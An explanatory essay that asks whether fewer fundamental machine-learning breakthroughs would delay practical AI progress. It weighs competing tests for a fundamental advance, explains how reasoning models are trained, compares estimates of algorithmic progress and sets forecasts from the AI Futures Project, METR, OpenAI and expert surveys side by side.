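# Will a slowdown in fundamental machine-learning advances delay practical AI progress?

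## The question and the argument behind it

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Since about 2012, most of the field's well-known results, from image recognition to chatbots that write software, have come from neural networks. Those results depended on a handful of major new ideas. Some observers think such ideas now come less often, and that useful AI will therefore arrive later than optimists expect.

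### Neural networks and their training

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple curve. The result feeds the next layer of units. The weights, or parameters, determine what the network does, and they start out random. To train a language model, a computer feeds the network a stretch of text, has it assign probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and scores how wrong it was. The computer then uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly that way. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats over trillions of tokens.

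*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the AI news publication Transformer, traces the idea to the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. Most of the field had set the perceptron aside by 1971. Today's large models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

A neural network's architecture determines which units feed into which, and in what order. Before the late 2010s, the standard architecture for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). It is a recurrent network, which means it processes a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Details from early in a long passage tend to fade from that summary. Training is also slow, because each step depends on the one before it and so can't take full advantage of chips built to do thousands of calculations at once.

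In 2017 a team at Google introduced the transformer, which dropped the running summary that recurrent models use. Its central operation, attention, connects each position in a text directly to the others, and the network computes the strengths of these connections anew for every text. During training a computer can process all positions in parallel, which made far larger training runs practical and mattered at least as much as the better memory. Language researchers switched quickly. *Citations Are Late* (2026), a study of 39,116 papers on language processing from 2013 to 2022, reports that the share of recurrent models fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% by 2022, while the transformer's share rose from zero to 47%.

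Developers now train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which gives it most of its general knowledge. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, reason through long problems or use tools such as a web browser. They do this with sample answers, human ratings and, increasingly, problems whose solutions a computer can check.

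The size of a training run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that it consumes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴. Compute matters because a model's prediction error falls with it in a regular way. Researchers fit a curve to that relation and call it a scaling law. In its simplest form:

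error = E + a / Cᵇ

Here C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. The exponent b is small. If it were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the removable error, and halving that error would take roughly a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Scaling is therefore a dependable but very expensive way to improve a model. A better method reaches the same error with less compute, and researchers express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain. Prediction error is only a proxy for usefulness, and a small drop in it can accompany an ability that people notice at once.

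### The argument for delay

A fundamental advance, in the sense the argument needs, is a new method or architecture that changes what neural networks can learn or how well they scale. The transformer is the usual example. A refinement that trains the same network slightly faster would not qualify. With that definition the argument runs:

1. Fundamental advances have become rarer.
2. Practical progress depends on a steady supply of them.
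3. Compute, data and engineering cannot replace that supply over the period in question.
4. So practical progress will be delayed.

Few people state all four steps of the argument together, but well-known researchers hold parts of it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In remarks that Transformer quotes, he concludes that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers," which bears on whether compute can keep substituting for new ideas. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). That could be true even if many advances short of human-level AI, such as automated programming, arrive without delay. The Transformer article also concedes that scaling still works well enough that there is little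 hard evidence it will soon stop working.

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) count three major breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012; the transformer; and the wave of large language models that they date from 2022. They argue that each one raised the number of ideas in circulation and then exhausted them faster than the last. By their dates, the breakthroughs came about five years apart, which doesn't suggest they are becoming rarer, but three events are too few to establish a rate. They also note that people predicted imminent stagnation after each one.

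Even if fundamental advances are rare, practical progress doesn't necessarily slow. The transformer was five years old when ChatGPT turned language models into a mass product in late 2022, so developers can keep building on an existing advance for years. The argument therefore has to claim that practical progress depends on a steady supply of new advances, which is a much stronger claim than that the big ideas mattered. And if companies can get the same improvement by buying more chips, a shortage of new ideas raises their costs without delaying them.

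The argument also depends heavily on which period "over the period in question" refers to. Compute might substitute for ideas until 2028 but no longer do so by 2040, in which case the argument would be wrong about the nearest forecasts and right about the distant ones. Even a sound version of the argument shows only that a slowdown would delay progress, and the length of the delay has to be estimated separately.

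### Which progress, and late compared with what

"Practical progress" can mean growth in capability (what AI systems can do) or in use (how much useful work people and firms get from them). A research slowdown would affect capability first. Use can keep growing on existing models, because most organisations have yet to exploit what those models can already do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A pause in research that month would not have made its customers stop using it.

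"Delay" needs a point of comparison, and people use at least three:

- Progress is slower than its own past trend.
- Progress comes later than optimists forecast.
- Progress comes later than it would have if breakthroughs had continued.

Whether AI capability is late depends on what it is compared with. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of rapid AI development that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Capability was therefore behind an optimistic forecast, though it was not behind its own trend. A standard measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In April, the AI Futures Project had shortened its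 estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because new models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024. Nobody could tell whether capability was late compared with a world of more frequent breakthroughs, because that world cannot be observed.

By November, METR, an independent organisation that measures AI capabilities, had spent 11 weeks examining research inside Anthropic. Its main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), was that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI assistance. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*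 that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which actual progress had been trailing in August.

This evidence counts against the view that progress is already slowing, though it covers only one company. It also leaves open the role of fundamental advances. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Outsiders cannot tell whether the redacted material includes a major new method or only a long list of refinements.

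### What the optimists forecast

The most prominent optimistic date comes from OpenAI, which said in *Research acceleration*, a post of 6 September 2026, that it aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. By its own measurements, it had already reached an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI gives no probability of meeting the 2028 target, and it benefits if others believe it will.

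The AI Futures Project attaches probabilities to milestones such as the automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave median dates of November 2027 (Daniel Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland), all assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In April, Kokotajlo's median had been mid-2028 and Lifland's mid-2030. The ranges around the medians are very wide, and Lifland left a one-in-ten chance that the automated coder comes after October 2070.

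Their simplest model extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over unaided work. He takes the gain to double every five months and places the automated coder at a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The starting point is disputable, because an earlier METR study had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR itself thought these figures too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the forecast date by about a year. The calculation has no term for breakthroughs and depends on whatever has driven the trend, including new ideas, continuing at the same rate. The argument for delay disputes that assumption.

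In November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher, one that would let a company do without human researchers, will likely arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, yet their date for it is earlier than two of the three August medians for the coder. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who also expects fast progress, agreed with moving the forecast earlier but put the chance of arrival in 2027 below one half.

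Others think the method puts too much weight on benchmarks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that the tasks AI completes in real work at OpenAI are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap has been widening. OpenAI's own numbers give him some support. In a November follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October. On METR's benchmark, a model tested in the spring had already reached 80% success at tasks of about three hours. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that real-world capability was lower than the benchmark implied. That capability was still rising fast, as OpenAI's figure had been 23% in March.

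Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is on the slow side. It reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. After including the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, the experts' implied probability of it happening by 2050 is about 40%.

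For those dates, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard is demanding, and a company could automate its own programming many years before any system met it, so 2050 and 2028 are partly answers to different questions.

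The difference between the milestones explains only part of the gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is, if anything, a higher bar for ability than the expert panel's milestone, though it has no cap on cost. In November the project's forecasters put the chance of such an AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The expert panel, answering half a year earlier and before METR's findings, gave its own milestone a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century.

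## What counts as a fundamental advance

Some people think there has been no fundamental advance in machine learning since the transformer, while others count two or three. They mostly agree about what researchers did in those years but disagree about which results were fundamental, and they rarely say what test they are using.

Three tests for a fundamental advance are common. An advance passes the novelty test if nobody had the idea before. It passes the test of measured effect if it makes training much cheaper or the resulting model much better. It passes the enabling test if developers can now do something that they could not have done before at any realistic price. The argument for delay relies on a definition that mixes all three. This definition works for the transformer, because the tests give the same result, but not for almost every advance since, because the results differ.

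### Making the tests concrete

Lu and colleagues measure novelty by treating each noun in the abstracts of 7.2 million computer-science papers as an idea. An idea is new the first time it appears in at least ten papers in two consecutive years. This method picks up fashions in vocabulary along with ideas. "Attention" was an ordinary noun in abstracts long before 2017, so the method would miss its role in the transformer but would count a catchy name for a minor variant. The results hold up when Lu and colleagues count noun phrases instead, which removes part of this concern.

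An advance's effect is usually measured as a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lets this gain vary with scale, because a method can save a larger share of the compute in a big training run than in a small one. There is no agreement on how large the gain must be for an advance to count as fundamental. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has offered a rough scale, quoted in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (Josephson, 2025): companies regularly find gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and "every once in a while" 10 times.

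On the enabling test, Freethink's 2025 essay *There are no new ideas in AI* proposes that each big breakthrough let networks learn from a source of data that nobody had used at scale: labelled images for AlexNet, the web's text for the transformer, human judgements for chatbots, and automatic checkers for reasoning models.

### Cases on which the tests disagree

The transformer comes closest to passing every test. Its gain was tens of times at the compute levels of its day, and it let developers train on much of the web. But researchers had added attention to recurrent networks for translation three years earlier, and the Google team's largest new step was to drop the recurrence.

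The Chinchilla correction is a stranger case because it changed no part of the network. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws that favoured spending extra compute mostly on larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team, which named its demonstration model Chinchilla, found that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier team had misestimated a curve, partly because it worked with small models. Fixing the mistake was equivalent to giving large training runs several times as much compute, while most of the design changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined were equivalent to less than 1.5 times as much each.

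A mixture-of-experts layer contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*. Gundlach and colleagues take the compute saving to be about twofold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, suggests threefold for DeepSeek's more elaborate version. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and most leading open models now use it, but it does not clearly pass any of the tests.

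FlashAttention, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, shows how the unit used to measure progress affects what counts as an advance. For a long text, attention produces a very large table of connection strengths, and a chip can spend much of its time moving that table in and out of slow memory. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory and never stores the whole table. It produces the same output with roughly the same amount of arithmetic, but it made some training setups up to three times faster. Josephson includes it among three refinements with a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5. Gundlach and colleagues leave it out because it saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

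Learning from human feedback scores even lower on measured effect. A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers turn it into an assistant. They use people's preferences between answers to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like. They then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make the language model produce answers that score well. None of this reduces the compute that pretraining needs, so its compute-equivalent gain there is zero. The method is usually dated to 2022, but researchers had already trained simulated robots from human preferences in 2017. Still, Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, credits it with producing the original ChatGPT, and few advances have a better claim to be fundamental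 by the enabling test.

Data curation, which has no identifiable inventor or date, consists of filtering web pages, choosing the mix of subjects and, increasingly, using existing models to write new training text. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, although the makers of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain. In the February 2026 essay's example, a small modern model called nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. The essay's breakdown of that saving, guessed by a self-described non-expert, is a factor of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also suspects that data accounts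 for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

### How a reasoning model learns

A reasoning model works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. The fullest public account of the training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, began with a pretrained model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer can check. The training repeats a short loop:

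1. The model writes 16 solutions to the same problem. It chooses each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program checks each one. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding it runs the code on test cases. It doesn't grade the reasoning in between.
3. The training software scores each solution against the other 15.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average solutions become more likely and those in below-average solutions less likely, with a limit on how far the model can move at once.

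The score in step 3 is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where r is the solution's reward. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving aside a second reward for laying out the answer properly. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct solution scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it scores +3.9, so a rare success gets a strong push. If all 16 fail, they are equally bad and the model learns nothing from that problem.

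DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these updates on 32 problems each, generating about 5.3 million solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although the team had given it no worked examples to imitate. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further stages, including training on human preferences, to make it readable and useful outside mathematics and code.

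### What the early ones were worth

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the gain. They fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several pairs of models and two mathematics benchmarks, MATH level 5 and a mock AIME, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

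Part of that gain requires extra computation every time someone uses the model. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons at length, it produces 10 to 20 times as many tokens as it does otherwise. Ho and Berg attribute the gain about equally to the training and to the longer thinking. Because the two factors multiply, a tenfold total means roughly threefold from each. They had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks they looked at showed essentially no improvement.

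They suggest that the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's on these benchmarks. This comparison is weak evidence, because most estimates of the transformer's gain measure how well a model predicts text, whereas theirs measures how many exam questions it gets right.

### Whether reasoning models qualify

Training models with an automatic checker is arguably a fundamental advance because it opened a new way to gain capability. Earlier post-training needed people to write or compare answers, which is slow and expensive. With a checker, Raschka points out, developers can use more computing power to improve models for as long as they have suitable problems. DeepSeek's reasoning training cost an estimated $294,000, on top of about $5 million for the base model's final training run.

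One argument against counting o1's training method as a fundamental advance is that it builds on existing techniques. Reinforcement learning of this type goes back to 1992, and prompting a model to reason step by step was already common before o1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method keeps the training objective of learning from human feedback but replaces the reward model with a checker.

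A more serious doubt is whether the training adds any ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) summarises the dispute. Several groups found that a pretrained model often solves more problems than its reasoning-trained version when both get many attempts at each one. A model can't earn a reward for a solution it never produces, so the training may only make it better at finding solutions it could already produce. Guo and colleagues themselves conclude that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which the training unlocks.

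*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* argues instead that practice on solvable small steps lets a model build long solutions that were absent before. Arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step problem about 12% of the time, but at 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Whether that is a new ability or an old one made reliable is partly a question of definition. It hardly matters for practical progress, since most users want one good answer and have no checker to pick it out of a thousand attempts. A better reason for caution is that computers can check only some kinds of problem. Guo and colleagues found no dependable automatic reward for tasks such as writing.

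### "Nothing new since backpropagation"

Old ingredients should not disqualify an advance from being fundamental, because nearly every advance has them. The standard example is backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each parameter contributed to a network's error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986, but Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying algorithm in 1970, and it rests on a rule of calculus from the seventeenth century. The claim that there has been "nothing new since backpropagation" would have been about equally justified in 2012, 2017, 2022 or 2024, so a test that rules out advances with old ingredients cannot detect a change of pace.

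According to Freethink, the mechanisms behind all the recent breakthroughs arguably existed by the 1990s. Cohen goes further in *There's Only One Idea In AI*, imagining a short paper that could have advanced the field by decades if someone had written it in 1995. But if such a short paper could have saved decades, then the hard part was finding the right combination of known mechanisms.

Novelty is better treated as a matter of degree. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, arranges the landmark discoveries as an evolutionary tree, so two systems can be compared by how far back they share an ancestor. Reasoning models are a late branch, the transformer is an earlier one, and deep learning is earlier still.

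### What the tests imply about the years since 2017

| Advance | New idea? | Saving in training compute | Newly possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Partly | Tens of times | Training on much of the web |
| Chinchilla correction (2022) | No | Several times, in large runs | Nothing |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Partly | None, but up to 3 times faster | Longer texts at a practical cost |
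| Learning from human feedback (2022) | No | None | Chatbots that follow instructions |
| Mixture-of-experts (in most open models by 2025) | No | 2 to 3 times | Little |
| Data curation (continuous) | No | Often up to 3 times | Little by itself |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Mostly no | About 10 times, on some benchmarks | Learning from automatic checkers |

By the novelty test, fundamental advances have slowed. The newsletter TheSequence observes that frontier models in 2026 still contain a transformer. Their main improvements come from data, reinforcement learning and tools. Nothing since the transformer appeared in 2017 has departed as far from earlier methods. Those nine years are a longer gap than the five between AlexNet and the transformer, though a single earlier gap is little basis for comparison.

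If fundamental advances are defined by their measured effect, whether they appear to be slowing depends on the threshold. The transformer meets a tenfold threshold, and reasoning models, which came seven years later, may also meet it. With a twofold threshold, qualifying advances have arrived every few years, and a slowdown is hard to see.

Fundamental advances appear to be speeding up when judged by the enabling test, but lists of breakthroughs tend to favor recent events. Freethink's four breakthroughs date from 2012, 2017, 2022 and 2024, and Astral Codex Ten's recent entries are nearly the same. Neither list includes residual networks (2015), which made it practical to train networks of over a hundred layers, or AlphaGo (2016), which beat one of the world's best Go players. A list drawn up in 2017 would probably have included both.

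The argument for delay must use the same test of what counts as fundamental throughout. The case that fundamental advances have become rarer is strongest if the test is novelty, but practical progress doesn't depend on advances that are fundamental in that sense, since chatbots and reasoning models came from recombining known parts. Progress does depend on advances that pass the enabling test, but those have not clearly become rarer.

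## How fast algorithms have improved

Counting advances depends heavily on the judgement of whoever draws up the list. Several researchers have instead estimated the combined effect of all advances from how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. If research were slowing, that fall should eventually slow too, and good enough measurements would show it.

### Gains in compute

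Multiplying a method's compute-equivalent gain, G, by the training compute a developer really spends, C, gives the effective compute:

effective compute = G × C

Suppose an older training method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some score and a newer one needs 2.5 × 10²⁴, a fourfold gain. A company that uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the newer method gets the result that the older one would have given at 4 × 10²⁵. Growth rates multiply in the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, so if methods also improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year.

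Most studies call this improvement "algorithmic progress". "Software progress" is more accurate, because the improvement comes from better training data as well as better algorithms.

The usual calculation makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that a better training recipe reduces the compute needed for a given capability by the same factor at every scale, so a fourfold gain at 10²¹ FLOP would still be fourfold at 10²⁵. This is false for the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The second is that software quality depends only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods on any given day. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development* (2026) contradicts this. It reports that developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed for the same capability, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency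 by a factor of 7.5 over the period it covers.

### Fixing a level of performance

The simplest way to estimate the rate of improvement is to choose a level of performance and find the least compute that any model had used to reach it by each date. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition by re-implementing published models and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012.

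The measured rate of algorithmic improvement depends on the performance level used for comparison. Old methods can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so the improvement looks small, but they might not reach a hard level with any realistic amount, which makes the improvement look enormous. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates that the choice of level alone can change the measured rate about tenfold.

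In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher applied the approach to language models released from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI.) He took capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks and drew a line for each of 12 score levels. The lines gave rates from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, though the highest rate was based on less than seven months of releases. The median was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted was about 60-fold.

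In the discussion under the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that two models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, drove the result. He argued that they had used unusually large amounts of compute for what they could do, which made later models look very efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress.

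Scher's title refers to catch-up, meaning how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing capability at lower cost. The argument for delay concerns the frontier, meaning how far better methods raise the highest capability achievable on a given budget. This is harder to measure because nobody in 2012 trained that year's model designs on today's budgets. Catch-up can be fast even when the frontier barely advances, because followers already know the capability is achievable and can often learn from the leader's model.

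### Fitting a model to many systems

The other approach is to write down an equation relating performance to compute and date, then find the constants that best match past systems. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a scaling law in which prediction error depends on a model's parameters, N, and its training tokens, D:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

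They then replaced N and D with effective values that each grow at a constant rate, so that the same parameters and text produce a better model in later years. Because training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of those two rates. In their preferred version the sum is 0.99 a year, so effective compute doubles every ln 2 / 0.99 = 0.70 years, or 8.4 months.

Ho and his co-authors used the errors of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of English text. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best versions gave almost the same central estimate, 7.8 months, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of equation.

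Prediction error on old text collections says little about mathematics or programming. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, placed 179 models on it, and fitted

capability = k × ln(C) + b

where k is the return on extra compute and b is software quality. They estimated k from families of Meta's Llama models, since within a family the recipe stays the same and only the compute changes. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about 6.

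That result is very sensitive to k. Using the value of k from the Llama 2 family gives a rate of about fourfold a year, while using the value from Llama 3.1 gives about twentyfold, because a lower return on compute means more of the observed improvement must have come from software. The team could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizons in a similar way. Within two model families, ten times the compute was associated with a horizon about 2.8 times as long. Horizons in METR's data have grown faster than this relationship would predict from training compute alone, and the difference implies software progress of about 3.5-fold a year.

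### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed, per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | 2.7× (halving every 8.4 months) | 1.8×–6.3× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR time horizons, some post-training | 3.5× | 2×–37× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks, distilled models excluded | 6× | 1×–50× (across three model families) |
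| Scher, 2025 (MIRI) | Catch-up, 2023–2025, some post-training | 16×–60×; his overall forecast is 20× | 2×–200× (80%) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 (Epoch AI) | Personal best guess, all training | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) |

Every interval in the table includes the whole range from twofold to sixfold a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates aren't independent. Anson Ho was a lead author of two of the papers, Scher and Whitfill both used Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and two of the estimates depend on Llama 3.1. Recalculating the 2024 study's estimate with updated data widened its interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. Ho himself says the evidence "looks pretty shoddy", though he thinks several times a year is still a reasonable reading.

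The oldest estimate is still the most widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) took its figure for algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an October paper, includes the 0.99 rate among the four it pools. Forecasts for the late 2020s therefore often use a rate based on data that end in 2023.

People often quote these figures alongside the price of using a finished model, which is a different quantity. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For openly available models, it attributes a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the match between this figure and the one for training as a sign that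 both are right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the fall in running costs mainly to companies making small copies of ever-better large models, in which case the similar numbers are a coincidence. Either way, cheaper models can make an existing ability more widely used without adding to what AI can do.

### A shrinking share at a steady rate

Ho and colleagues estimate that better pretraining methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Compute itself grew about a million-fold over the same period. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and the largest gain the team observed directly in its data was less than half that size.

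Shapley values divide the credit for lower prediction error by averaging how much each factor contributes across every order of adding the factors. By this measure, more compute and data account for 60–95% of the improvement, and algorithms for 5–40%. The algorithmic share was about 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, and about 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

Algorithms' share of progress may have fallen from 41% to 7% because spending on compute rose sharply around 2018, not because ideas were running out. Tamay Besiroglu, the study's other lead author, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that he preferred this explanation, in which algorithms kept improving at a roughly constant rate while compute grew rapidly.

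The team also tested whether the pace had changed by letting the rate of improvement differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was higher after the cutoff in every case, but only the 2017 cutoff produced a large difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and no sign of a slowdown after the transformer. They also warned that the test was statistically weak and could have missed a smaller change.

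### Whether a slowdown would show

If software progress had dropped from threefold to twofold a year at the start of 2024, developers two years later would need 2.25 times as much compute for a given result as on the old trend. Nobody could reliably detect such a slowdown from a mixed collection of public models, because differences between laboratories are many times larger than this gap and every interval in the table contains both rates. With training compute still growing fivefold a year, capability would be less than four months behind the old trend, so the practical effect over two years would be small.

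Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the errors in the data are not random, which would make a bigger slowdown harder to see. Laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the companies with the best methods also train on the most data, the calculation counts some of the gain from better methods as a gain from data, and so understates software progress. It overstates progress if those companies use less data because they can stay ahead without more. In his simulation, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

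Whitfill also compared the exponent for the return on extra data in the 2024 study, 0.04, with the exponent from controlled experiments, 0.37. Taken at face value, the difference would mean that the study overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and that the true improvement was about 12% a year rather than 2.7-fold. He calls this a first pass, since the two results could differ for other reasons, and the study itself attributed the gap to the size of the models in its data. Anson Ho still thought it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. The bias could also change over time, which would make a slowdown harder to detect. If the best methods moved from companies with large budgets to companies with small ones, measured progress would speed up even if true progress did not.

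Many leading companies no longer publish their training compute. Scher left out models whose compute he could not estimate with reasonable confidence, including o1, which may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. Including o1 would have lowered his estimated rate of progress at that level. Shah agreed that the omissions were a weakness but expected them to make progress look slower in most cases, so the direction of the error is disputed.

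Distillation distorts the figures more predictably. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the answers of a large, capable "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the student's compute gives a gain of more than thirtyfold, although the student could not have existed without the teacher. If all research into new methods had stopped in 2024, companies could have kept distilling their best models for some time, and catch-up rates like Scher's would have stayed high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes known distilled models for this reason, but outsiders can't always tell which models were distilled.

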